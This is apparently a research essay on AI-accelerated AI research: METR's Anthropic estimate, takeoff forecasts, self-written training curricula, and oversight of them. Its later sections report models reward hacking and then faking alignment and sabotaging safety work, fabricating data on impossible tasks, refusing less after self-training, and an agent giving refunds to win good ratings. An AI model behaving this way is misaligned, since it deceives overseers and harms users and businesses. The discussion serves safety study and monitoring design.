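The supply of research problems gets much less attention, because the AI system in this scenario formulates its own questions. The historical data contain the same hidden assumption, because each human researcher who joined the field brought questions and judgement as well as labour. If AI systems add much labour but few good questions, doubling the effort will bring less progress than it used to, and an *r* estimated from that history will be too high.

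### What METR measured at Anthropic

The best outside evidence of acceleration so far comes from METR, which published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. Their main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks.

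Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on this index have risen about 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval for this ratio is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. The ratio is 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

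METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, based mostly on evidence that Anthropic redacted. Some of the missing evidence seems to point towards faster progress. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimate rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 when METR added recent models that Anthropic had not released.

The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, in which somebody has already stated the problem and chosen how to mark the answer. It shows that Anthropic's models are improving at solving given problems about twice as fast as before. They may not be improving as quickly at finding problems. METR also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

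Earlier measurements suggest that the distinction matters. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well several growth curves predicted later results on four measures of capability. Progress had sped up on three of them: the ECI, METR's task lengths and an index of mathematics scores. Two straight lines fit best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as earlier models.

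The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code for an unusual machine-learning task, without outside tools. Epoch AI points out that the three measures that did accelerate consist mainly of programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and companies have concentrated their reinforcement learning. We would expect this pattern if progress is fastest where good training problems are plentiful. But the evidence is thin, because WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

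If the supply of research problems is fixed, the two-input model allows a speed-up of at most 1.2 with a ρ of −4 and at most 2 with a ρ of −1. METR's figure of 1.9 would then rule out a ρ of −4 and barely fit a ρ of −1. So either optimization power can partly replace good research problems, or their supply has grown too. This inference assumes that the model is right to weight the two inputs equally and that benchmark scores reflect the progress of research.

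*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If a shortage of research questions were already severe, we would expect people inside Anthropic to notice it. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell whether METR considered such a shortage.

### How much of the speed-up came from compute?

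METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that this conclusion leaves out the compute researchers use for experiments. An idea is of little use until somebody tests it, so a company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas to test should give them more compute.

The argument uses an equation from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

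software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Suppose AI doubles research labour. If compute stays the same, progress is 2^0.55 (1.46) times as fast. If the company also doubles its research compute, progress is twice as fast, and labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. If we split the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI in the same proportion, AI accounts for 44% of the acceleration and research compute for 36%.

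The split assumes that extra compute always costs the same. If compute gets more expensive as the company buys more or diverts more from customers, the company will add less of it, and AI will account for more of the combined gain. In the same model, AI's share rises from 55% to 80% if the marginal cost of research compute increases about 2.4 times each time the amount of compute doubles.

A larger weakness is that Tadepalli infers the extra compute from what a sensible company would do. Anthropic has much more hardware than it used to. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But this total includes the cost of serving customers and doesn't show whether experiments received a larger share.

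Even if the accounting is right, some of the disagreement is about what counts as AI's contribution. The extra compute was worth buying because AI had made it easier to produce things to test, so one could credit the effects of that compute to AI too. In practice, though, an acceleration that depends on ever more research compute will slow down when the company can't get enough of it.

Both sides of this dispute are about optimization power. The supply of problems comes up in the researchers' remarks, which we have second-hand from Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post. One researcher says people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see what works, which suggests that they already had ideas but coding had limited how many they could test. Another is "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". Two remarks can't establish much, but they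 fit a model in which faster solving eventually exposes a shortage of things worth trying.

### The case for a fast takeoff

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues in three steps that a doubling of overall progress means AI is helping researchers by far more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see its redacted parts.

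1. Capability depends on training compute and on "compute multipliers" from better software. Suppose each contributes one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four while compute still contributes one, the multipliers must contribute three. Cotra allows for uncertainty and uses a range of two to three times the old rate.
2. Finding compute multipliers takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and ρ is close to 0, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, which is about four to nine times.
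3. Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. After several months of this, the necessary increase may be around ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate that internal models make them about 12 times as productive, close to Cotra's figure. If better models speed up their work even more, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

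The result depends heavily on the second step, which concerns compute. If ρ is −1, no amount of labour could make research more than twice as fast on the same compute, so a threefold speed-up would require more hardware. The third step partly concerns problems, because it assumes that good ideas get harder to find as researchers use them up.

Cotra compares the effect to each researcher living ten days for every day that passes outside, with thinking and reading sped up as much as typing. In this comparison, AI also speeds up the choice of research questions. If AI instead mainly speeds up coding and experiments, choosing what to do next takes up a growing share of the work, as in the example of the ten-week project.

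The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its 2025 scenario AI 2027, also revised its forecasts because of METR's assessment. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the use of AI now makes AI progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The extra 0.7 is about 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's assessment. Under the group's most aggressive model, the chance of such a large effect by November 2026 had been less than 4%.

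The forecasts concern a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly a system that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI. Lifland and colleagues extrapolate several trends:

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
| --- | --- |
| Research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Productivity gains reported by Anthropic's staff | Mid-2028 |
| Share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
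| Research speed-up for each point on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |

These methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because several rely on METR's estimate or Anthropic's own data. If AI accounts for only 44% of the acceleration, as Tadepalli calculates, the 1.7 falls to about 1.4. The dates also move later if the model has to match an estimate that AI's contribution was only 1.2 in May 2026.

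The group's views have changed quickly. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later revised this to about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their forecast dates only slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. By November, they put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the scenario. The February and November results don't contradict each other, because AI's contribution to research is a different quantity from overall progress, but the changes show how much the forecast depends on one new measurement.

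The forecast's assumption about research taste is the one most relevant to the supply of problems. Research taste is judgement about which directions and experiments are worth pursuing, and the forecast assumes that AI's taste will keep improving at its recent rate. In the median run of the full model, AI matches a typical researcher's taste by September 2026. Public evidence is less encouraging, since in Anthropic's own test its model rarely improved on next steps that researchers had chosen well. If taste keeps up with AI's other abilities, a shortage of research problems would do little to slow takeoff.

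### The case for slower progress

Lambert expects AI to become central to AI research without causing a fast takeoff. In this account, runaway self-improvement requires a loop that runs without human help, produces larger gains each time, and never loses efficiency. Lambert doubts that any of these conditions will hold, because friction grows as the loop speeds up.

The first friction, that only narrow research is easy to automate, is an argument about problems. Lambert says over 90% of the difficulty in post-training (the training after a model's initial training on text) is in gaining the last 1–3% of performance without making the model worse at other things. That target is hard to state as a single score. Lambert also expects more repetition as more agents work on a problem. In the two-input model, ten agents that try the same ideas increase *O* much more than *Q*.

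Another argument is the "complexity brake", Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's term for the idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. Allen cited the number of patents per thousand people, which peaked between 1850 and 1900. This is weak evidence about AI, because patents vary greatly in value and a fall in patents per person doesn't show that the total effect of invention is slowing down.

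Lambert wrote in March, before METR's assessment. A doubled rate of progress is evidence against roughly linear improvement, but weaker evidence than it first seems, because Lambert expected models to improve rapidly at narrow, measurable tasks, which are the tasks METR's index covers. The disagreement is over how much such gains help with research without a clearly defined target.

In Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the objection is quantitative. Naam estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong just to sustain itself. In terms of Yudkowsky's comparison with a reactor, *k* would be between 0.1 and 0.2, so an improvement would lead to a tenth or a fifth of another. The total effect of one unit of outside improvement is

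1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1 / (1 − *k*)

or between 1.11 and 1.25 units. The economists' figures from earlier, an estimated 9% gain in research productivity where 15% would sustain acceleration, correspond to a *k* of about 0.6 and a total of 2.5 units. The two estimates come from different models, but a gap this large suggests that nobody knows the strength of the loop with much precision.

Several of Naam's arguments are about compute, chiefly that keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources and that huge increases in inputs bring sharply diminishing returns. Others are about problems. Naam thinks that ideas get harder to find and that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, partly because benchmarks come with the question already chosen. Naam also argues that there were no signs of runaway acceleration, but the essay appeared in September, about six weeks before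 METR's assessment, which is now the main evidence against that claim. A doubling is still far from an explosion, and Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

### Slow, uneven and delayed paths

The table uses the two-input model to show what these positions imply over several years. It assumes that optimization power doubles every year, that ρ is −1, and that progress does not affect optimization power. Any differences therefore come from the supply of problems.

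| Supply of problems | Start | Year 2 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed | 1 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Grows as the square root of optimization power | 1 | 2.7 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 14 |
| Fixed until year 4, then grows eightfold a year | 1 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 13 | 64 |

With a fixed supply of problems, AI progress speeds up at first, and then its speed levels off. The speed rises by 33% in the first year but by only 6% in the fourth. The early years would look much like the beginning of an explosion. This slow path would follow if people continued to choose the research questions and could not choose them any faster.

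Progress could also be uneven, because some fields have far more usable problems than others. In mathematics, the supply of problems may grow as fast as the AI's ability to solve them, but it probably grows more slowly in fields such as management, where success is hard to define. A tenfold increase in optimization power would make progress 10 times faster in a field where the supply of problems kept pace, and 1.8 times faster in one where it stayed fixed.

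AI research contains work of both kinds. If half of its working time today goes to each, the overall speed-up is

1 / (0.5/10 + 0.5/1.8) ≈ 3.1.

An index of only well-specified tasks would show a figure much closer to 10. Epoch AI found acceleration in programming and mathematics but not on WeirdML, which is some evidence that progress is already uneven in this way.

The bottom row shows the delayed path. For four years the solver gets stronger, but there are too few good problems to use most of its extra ability. Then models learn to find worthwhile problems, and the supply catches up with the solver within two years. Progress rises from 1.9 times the original rate to 64 times. The jump is larger than it would have been in year 1 because so much unused optimization power has built up. Real progress would be less abrupt if models gradually learned to find problems, or if compute for experiments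 ran short.

Models became better at designing AI evaluations over the past year, which is some evidence that they are gradually getting better at finding good problems. If this skill improves with general ability, a plateau caused by a shortage of problems may not last. Slow progress is more likely if the skill depends on something that more training doesn't supply, such as long experience of which questions turned out to matter.

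A speed-up of 1.9 fits all three rows of the table, since it occurs during the second year in the middle row and around the fourth in the other two. Later measurements would distinguish the rows, because continued growth in optimization power should bring almost no further acceleration if the supply of problems is fixed. Measuring the supply directly would also help. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company track how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it allocates compute. None of these measurements would show whether the company is running short of research questions worth pursuing.

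## What a limit on problems would mean for human control

If AI systems depend on people for good problems, people can influence what the systems learn. That influence would shrink if the systems learned to write their own problems, and a shortage of good problems gives companies a strong reason to teach them to do so.

### Control through the curriculum

The hopeful argument starts from the idea that a system gets better at what it practises. If people write or approve the problems, they can choose which subjects the system studies, read the curriculum before training starts, and hold back problems that teach dangerous skills. They can also slow its improvement by giving it fewer problems. They can do all this without understanding the system's weights, which are billions of numbers that researchers can only partly interpret. A programming exercise, by comparison, is usually a page or so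 of text and code.

Some of the experiments with self-written exercises support this argument. Bailey and colleagues' solver gained nothing on its target theorems from practising unrelated ones, so the choice of problems strongly affected what it learned. But skills also spread between subjects. Absolute Zero's code model practised only on programs, yet it improved a lot at mathematics. Withholding problems in one subject may therefore not stop a model from learning that subject by practising others.

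### Withholding hacking from Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried withholding a subject from Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that anyone can download, launched in October 2026. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws during this training, although nobody had set out to teach it to do so. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both, kept the general coding tasks, and then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts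 to produce a working attack.

A version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of these tasks, and the released version solved 81%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Leaving out the security material doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of the 57-point rise since Kimi K3. Because percentages understate changes near the top of a scale, the effect is larger in log-odds, where it undid a little over a quarter of the rise.

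Most of the gain therefore remained, probably because finding and exploiting a flaw takes many of the same skills as ordinary programming. However, Kimi K3.1 Pro could already solve a third of the tasks at the start, so this did not test withholding a subject from the beginning. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports a similar figure for Kimi K3, 32.2%, from a separate test by the British and American governments.

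Withholding may work better for facts that a model can't deduce from what it has read, such as the result of an unpublished laboratory experiment. It may work less well for attacks on a program, because a good enough programmer can find them from the source code.

Moonshot wanted only to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). By Moonshot's figures, the released model meets that standard, since it scored below the best closed models and an open model from DeepSeek, which scored 85.7%. But DeepSeek's score also shows that one company can do little to keep a capability from the public. Other people can also download Moonshot's model and give it the missing practice. At the prices Barber and Denain heard, a thousand security tasks would cost between $200,000 and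 $2 million.

### The pressure to automate problem-setting

Supplying problems gives people the most control over AI self-improvement when problems are scarce, but that is also when a company gains the most from automating the supply. In the two-input model, extra problems become more valuable as optimization power grows relative to the supply of problems. A company that used only human-written problems would then fall behind competitors that automated the work.

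Once a proposer writes the curriculum, people no longer choose the individual exercises, only the rule that rewards the proposer. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) explains why this gives people only indirect control. It distinguishes what the designer wants, what the algorithm rewards, and what the agents learn to pursue. A designer might want a safe and capable mathematician. The algorithm rewards the proposer for exercises that the solver sometimes gets right, which is only a guess about what will produce such a mathematician. The solver may then learn to pursue something else, such as passing the checker.

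Evolution rewarded survival and reproduction, but the desires it gave people don't always serve those ends. Hunger kept our ancestors fed, yet in rich countries, Ecoffet and colleagues note, more people now die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation. They also see a benefit in this gap, because people who reflect on their inherited desires can pursue justice or knowledge instead. They warn that the gap makes open-ended search hard to reconcile with the usual safety aim of making an AI's goals match its designers'.

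Attempts to steer such processes have had mixed results. Breeders can produce tame foxes within 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia to control a pest did great ecological damage and left the pest unaffected. One difference is that breeders choose which animals reproduce in every generation, whereas nobody could control the toads once they had spread. By analogy, approving each new round of exercises should give people more control than setting a reward once and letting the proposer run.

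### Novelty and predictability

An open-ended process keeps producing things that are new to an observer, so the observer can't fully predict them. Hughes and colleagues point out that such a process is harder to direct than an ordinary learning agent, because it often has no fixed objective to adjust. People may also not know what needs their attention, so the system has to alert them to unexpected and important results. Without direction, it could produce obscure theorems or useless proteins. Companies would therefore want some control over it for commercial reasons, even if they cared little about safety.

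Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, set out the problem for an inspector. At time *t*, the inspector estimates

risk of a future product = its expected harm, given everything seen up to *t*

and approves the product if the risk is below some limit. Suppose the limit is 1. After ten rounds of exercises, the inspector might put the risk of round 20 at 0.5 and the risk of round 40 at 3. Approving round 20 then tells us little about round 40, and the inspector has to keep checking.

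This doesn't show that later rounds will be dangerous. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that novelty and learnability alone don't imply that a system will become misaligned. AlphaGo's moves surprised experts, but everyone knew that its next output would be a Go move. The rules of Go limited both the harm it could do and what it could learn. Systems that write their exercises as computer programs no longer have that limit on their supply of problems, so they have also lost much of the protection it gave.

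Sheth and colleagues also argue that safety, speed and novelty form a trilemma, in which improving any two makes the third worse. They describe this as structural, but their main example is a single fast-growing collection of add-ons for AI agents, in which a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities. The claim seems too strong. In Pu and colleagues' experiments, the solver improved only when a filter rejected faulty exercises, so a check can help progress as well as safety. The trade-off is more convincing when people do the checking, because their reading speed is limited.

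### The "uh-oh moment" and measured declines in safety

The best-known warning sign from a self-written curriculum is what Zhao and colleagues called an "uh-oh moment". While inventing a Python puzzle, the version of Absolute Zero built on Llama-3.1-8B wrote in its reasoning that the aim was to outsmart intelligent machines and less intelligent humans. This is a single reasoning trace, and it may reflect the proposer's task, which was to write puzzles that a solver would find hard, and the many similar boasts in its training data. Nothing suggests that the model acted on the idea.

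The trace does show a gap in Absolute Zero's automatic checks, which confirm that an exercise works but don't cover the reasoning behind it or what it might teach. Reading every exercise would be slow. The system could propose up to 192 per training step, or 38,400 in 200 steps, which would take a person 640 hours at a minute each.

Measurements of behaviour are stronger evidence. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested models before and after they trained on tasks they had generated themselves. The models included Absolute Zero models with 7 and 14 billion parameters and an agent with 70 billion. All became less safe, for example by complying with more harmful requests. Shao and colleagues then repeated Absolute Zero's training on two 7-billion-parameter models and tested them every ten steps. Safety declined gradually over the 200 steps.

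This is a problem for the hopeful argument because the exercises were ordinary programming puzzles, which a person screening for dangerous subjects would have had little reason to reject. One likely cause is forgetting, since a model that practises only puzzles gets no practice at refusing harmful requests. In a related test, an agent that had trained itself to use a computer carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused, and no longer avoided phishing websites.

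These comparisons don't show that self-written exercises are worse than human-written ones, because the same amount of training on human-written puzzles might have done as much damage. The Absolute Zero models also started from base models, which have had little training to refuse requests. The 70-billion-parameter agent is better evidence on this point because it started from a model that had already been trained to refuse them.

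An agent can change in this way even if its weights stay fixed. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent, built on a 480-billion-parameter model, write down strategies from its attempts to fix software. When it could use those notes, its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Someone who inspected only the training problems would miss this, because the change came from the agent's notes on its own work.

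### Harm from badly posed problems

A problem with a faulty test of success can also do harm, because training on it may reward cheating. Anthropic studied this in 2025 with a model trained in programming environments from the company's own training runs that were open to known cheats. Once the model had learned to cheat on these tasks, it also misbehaved in ways it hadn't been trained to, such as pretending to share its developers' aims and sabotaging work on AI safety.

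The researchers told the model about possible cheats beforehand, so the study doesn't show how often this happens in normal training. It does show that the damage can spread well beyond the faulty tasks. When the researchers told the model that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. This suggests that the harm depended on how the model interpreted its cheating, as well as on the reward.

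Hard tasks are especially risky under GRPO. Suppose a model can't solve a task honestly but cheats successfully in 1% of its attempts. A group of 64 attempts then has a 47% chance (1 − 0.99^64) of including at least one cheat. If it includes exactly one, the average reward is 1/64 and the cheating attempt gets an advantage of about +7.9, compared with +1 for a correct answer to a task the model solves half the time. A proposer rewarded for difficulty is trained to propose tasks with low solve rates, where the update reinforces a rare cheat most strongly.

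Impossible tasks can also lead models to be dishonest. Chen and colleagues' survey of self-improvement describes a benchmark in which the only right response is to admit failure. When the data needed for a study were missing, all seven leading models tested made up data instead of saying that the task was impossible. Removing the explicit pressure to finish made the models much more likely to disclose that they had made up data, but they still made it up. A curriculum that a model writes for itself may contain many impossible tasks, since a low solve rate can mean that a question is either hard or broken.

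The same fault can appear in a deployed agent that learns from ratings. Shao and colleagues give the example of a customer-service agent that learns that refunds are associated with good ratings and starts offering refunds nobody asked for. In more than 60% of the 40 similar test cases they wrote, leading models chose whatever had earned good feedback before, at the expense of the user or the business.

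### Problems and compute as targets for regulation

Regulators have so far paid more attention to compute than to problems. The EU's AI Act of 2024, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The two inputs differ in ways that matter to a regulator:

| | Compute | Training problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unit of measurement | Chips or arithmetic operations | None that reflects how much a problem teaches |
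| Suppliers | A few chipmakers and large data centres | Dozens of small firms, AI companies' staff, and models |
| Copying | Requires another chip | Almost free |
| Signs visible from outside | Chip sales, buildings and electricity use | Very few |
| What it tells a regulator | Roughly how capable a model might be | Which skills the model has practised |

Compute is much easier to count and restrict than problems are. Problems are more informative, but a limit on their number would mean little, because a model may learn less from a million near-identical puzzles than from a hundred good ones. A company could also copy a restricted set onto a memory stick.

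If problems are the bottleneck, a cap on compute also slows progress less than it seems to. In the two-input model, with ρ at −1 and ten times today's optimization power, halving optimization power would slow progress by 8%, whereas halving the supply of problems would slow it by 48%. This assumes that people write the problems. If models write them, a cap on compute restricts both inputs, provided the rule counts the compute used to write problems. A rule that covered only the chips used to train the network would have missed most of AlphaZero's hardware, which generated games.

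Chen and colleagues report a similar concern about thresholds. Companies now use a larger share of their compute to run models and a smaller share for initial training, which the thresholds were designed to measure. Outsiders find it especially hard to observe when a company feeds the results of running models back into training.

A regulator could restrict particular kinds of task instead, but many are useful for both attack and defence. A model that practises finding software flaws can help people repair their own systems, which is one of Moonshot's arguments for open models. In October 2026, China proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict exports of tools for finding vulnerabilities, AsiaOne reports. The proposal covers finished tools, not the tasks that taught a model to build them. Instead of limiting tasks, it may be more practical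 to require companies to report which subjects their models practise and what share of the tasks models wrote, and to let auditors read a sample of the tasks.

### Checks on a self-written curriculum

Sheth and colleagues propose layered monitoring, in which an automatic monitor that uses little compute checks everything and passes doubtful cases to a more capable model or a person. If the monitor flagged 2% of the 38,400 exercises in the earlier example, a person could read those in about 13 hours. Reading a random sample as well would help catch what the monitor missed. If one exercise in a thousand is dangerous, a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one, though the reader still has to recognize it.

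Other measures would limit the proposer directly. A novelty budget would restrict how much each round can differ from the last, so reviewers have time to understand the changes. Constrained exploration would keep new problems close to ones already known to be safe. Both would reduce the supply of problems, so companies short of problems would be tempted to relax them.

Ecoffet and colleagues suggest testing the process before relying on it. One test gives an algorithm a list of skills to develop and a list to avoid, and measures whether it can develop the first without ever becoming good at the second. Moonshot's result suggests this will be difficult when the skills overlap as much as programming and hacking do. Another test starts several runs from the same point with different random choices. If the results differ greatly, we can learn little about one run by inspecting another.

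None of these checks on the exercises would have caught the decline that Shao and colleagues found, because the exercises looked harmless. Repeated safety tests during training would have had a better chance, because the decline was gradual. A company that tested every ten steps could have stopped early or added exercises in refusing harmful requests. These tests detect only the kinds of harm somebody thought to include, which is why Sheth and colleagues want the tests to change as the system does.

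The system must also be unable to change the checks on it. Chen and colleagues describe researchers' argument that an agent able to change its own software could eventually change any safeguard inside it. In a self-written curriculum, the proposer should therefore not be able to edit the filter, the safety tests or the record of past exercises.

Sheth and colleagues want governments to require audits of sufficiently capable open-ended systems. An auditor could already read samples of the exercises and rerun the safety tests. But to verify a promise to slow down, an auditor would need a way to show that a training loop is not improving itself past an agreed threshold, and Chen and colleagues found no method for doing this.
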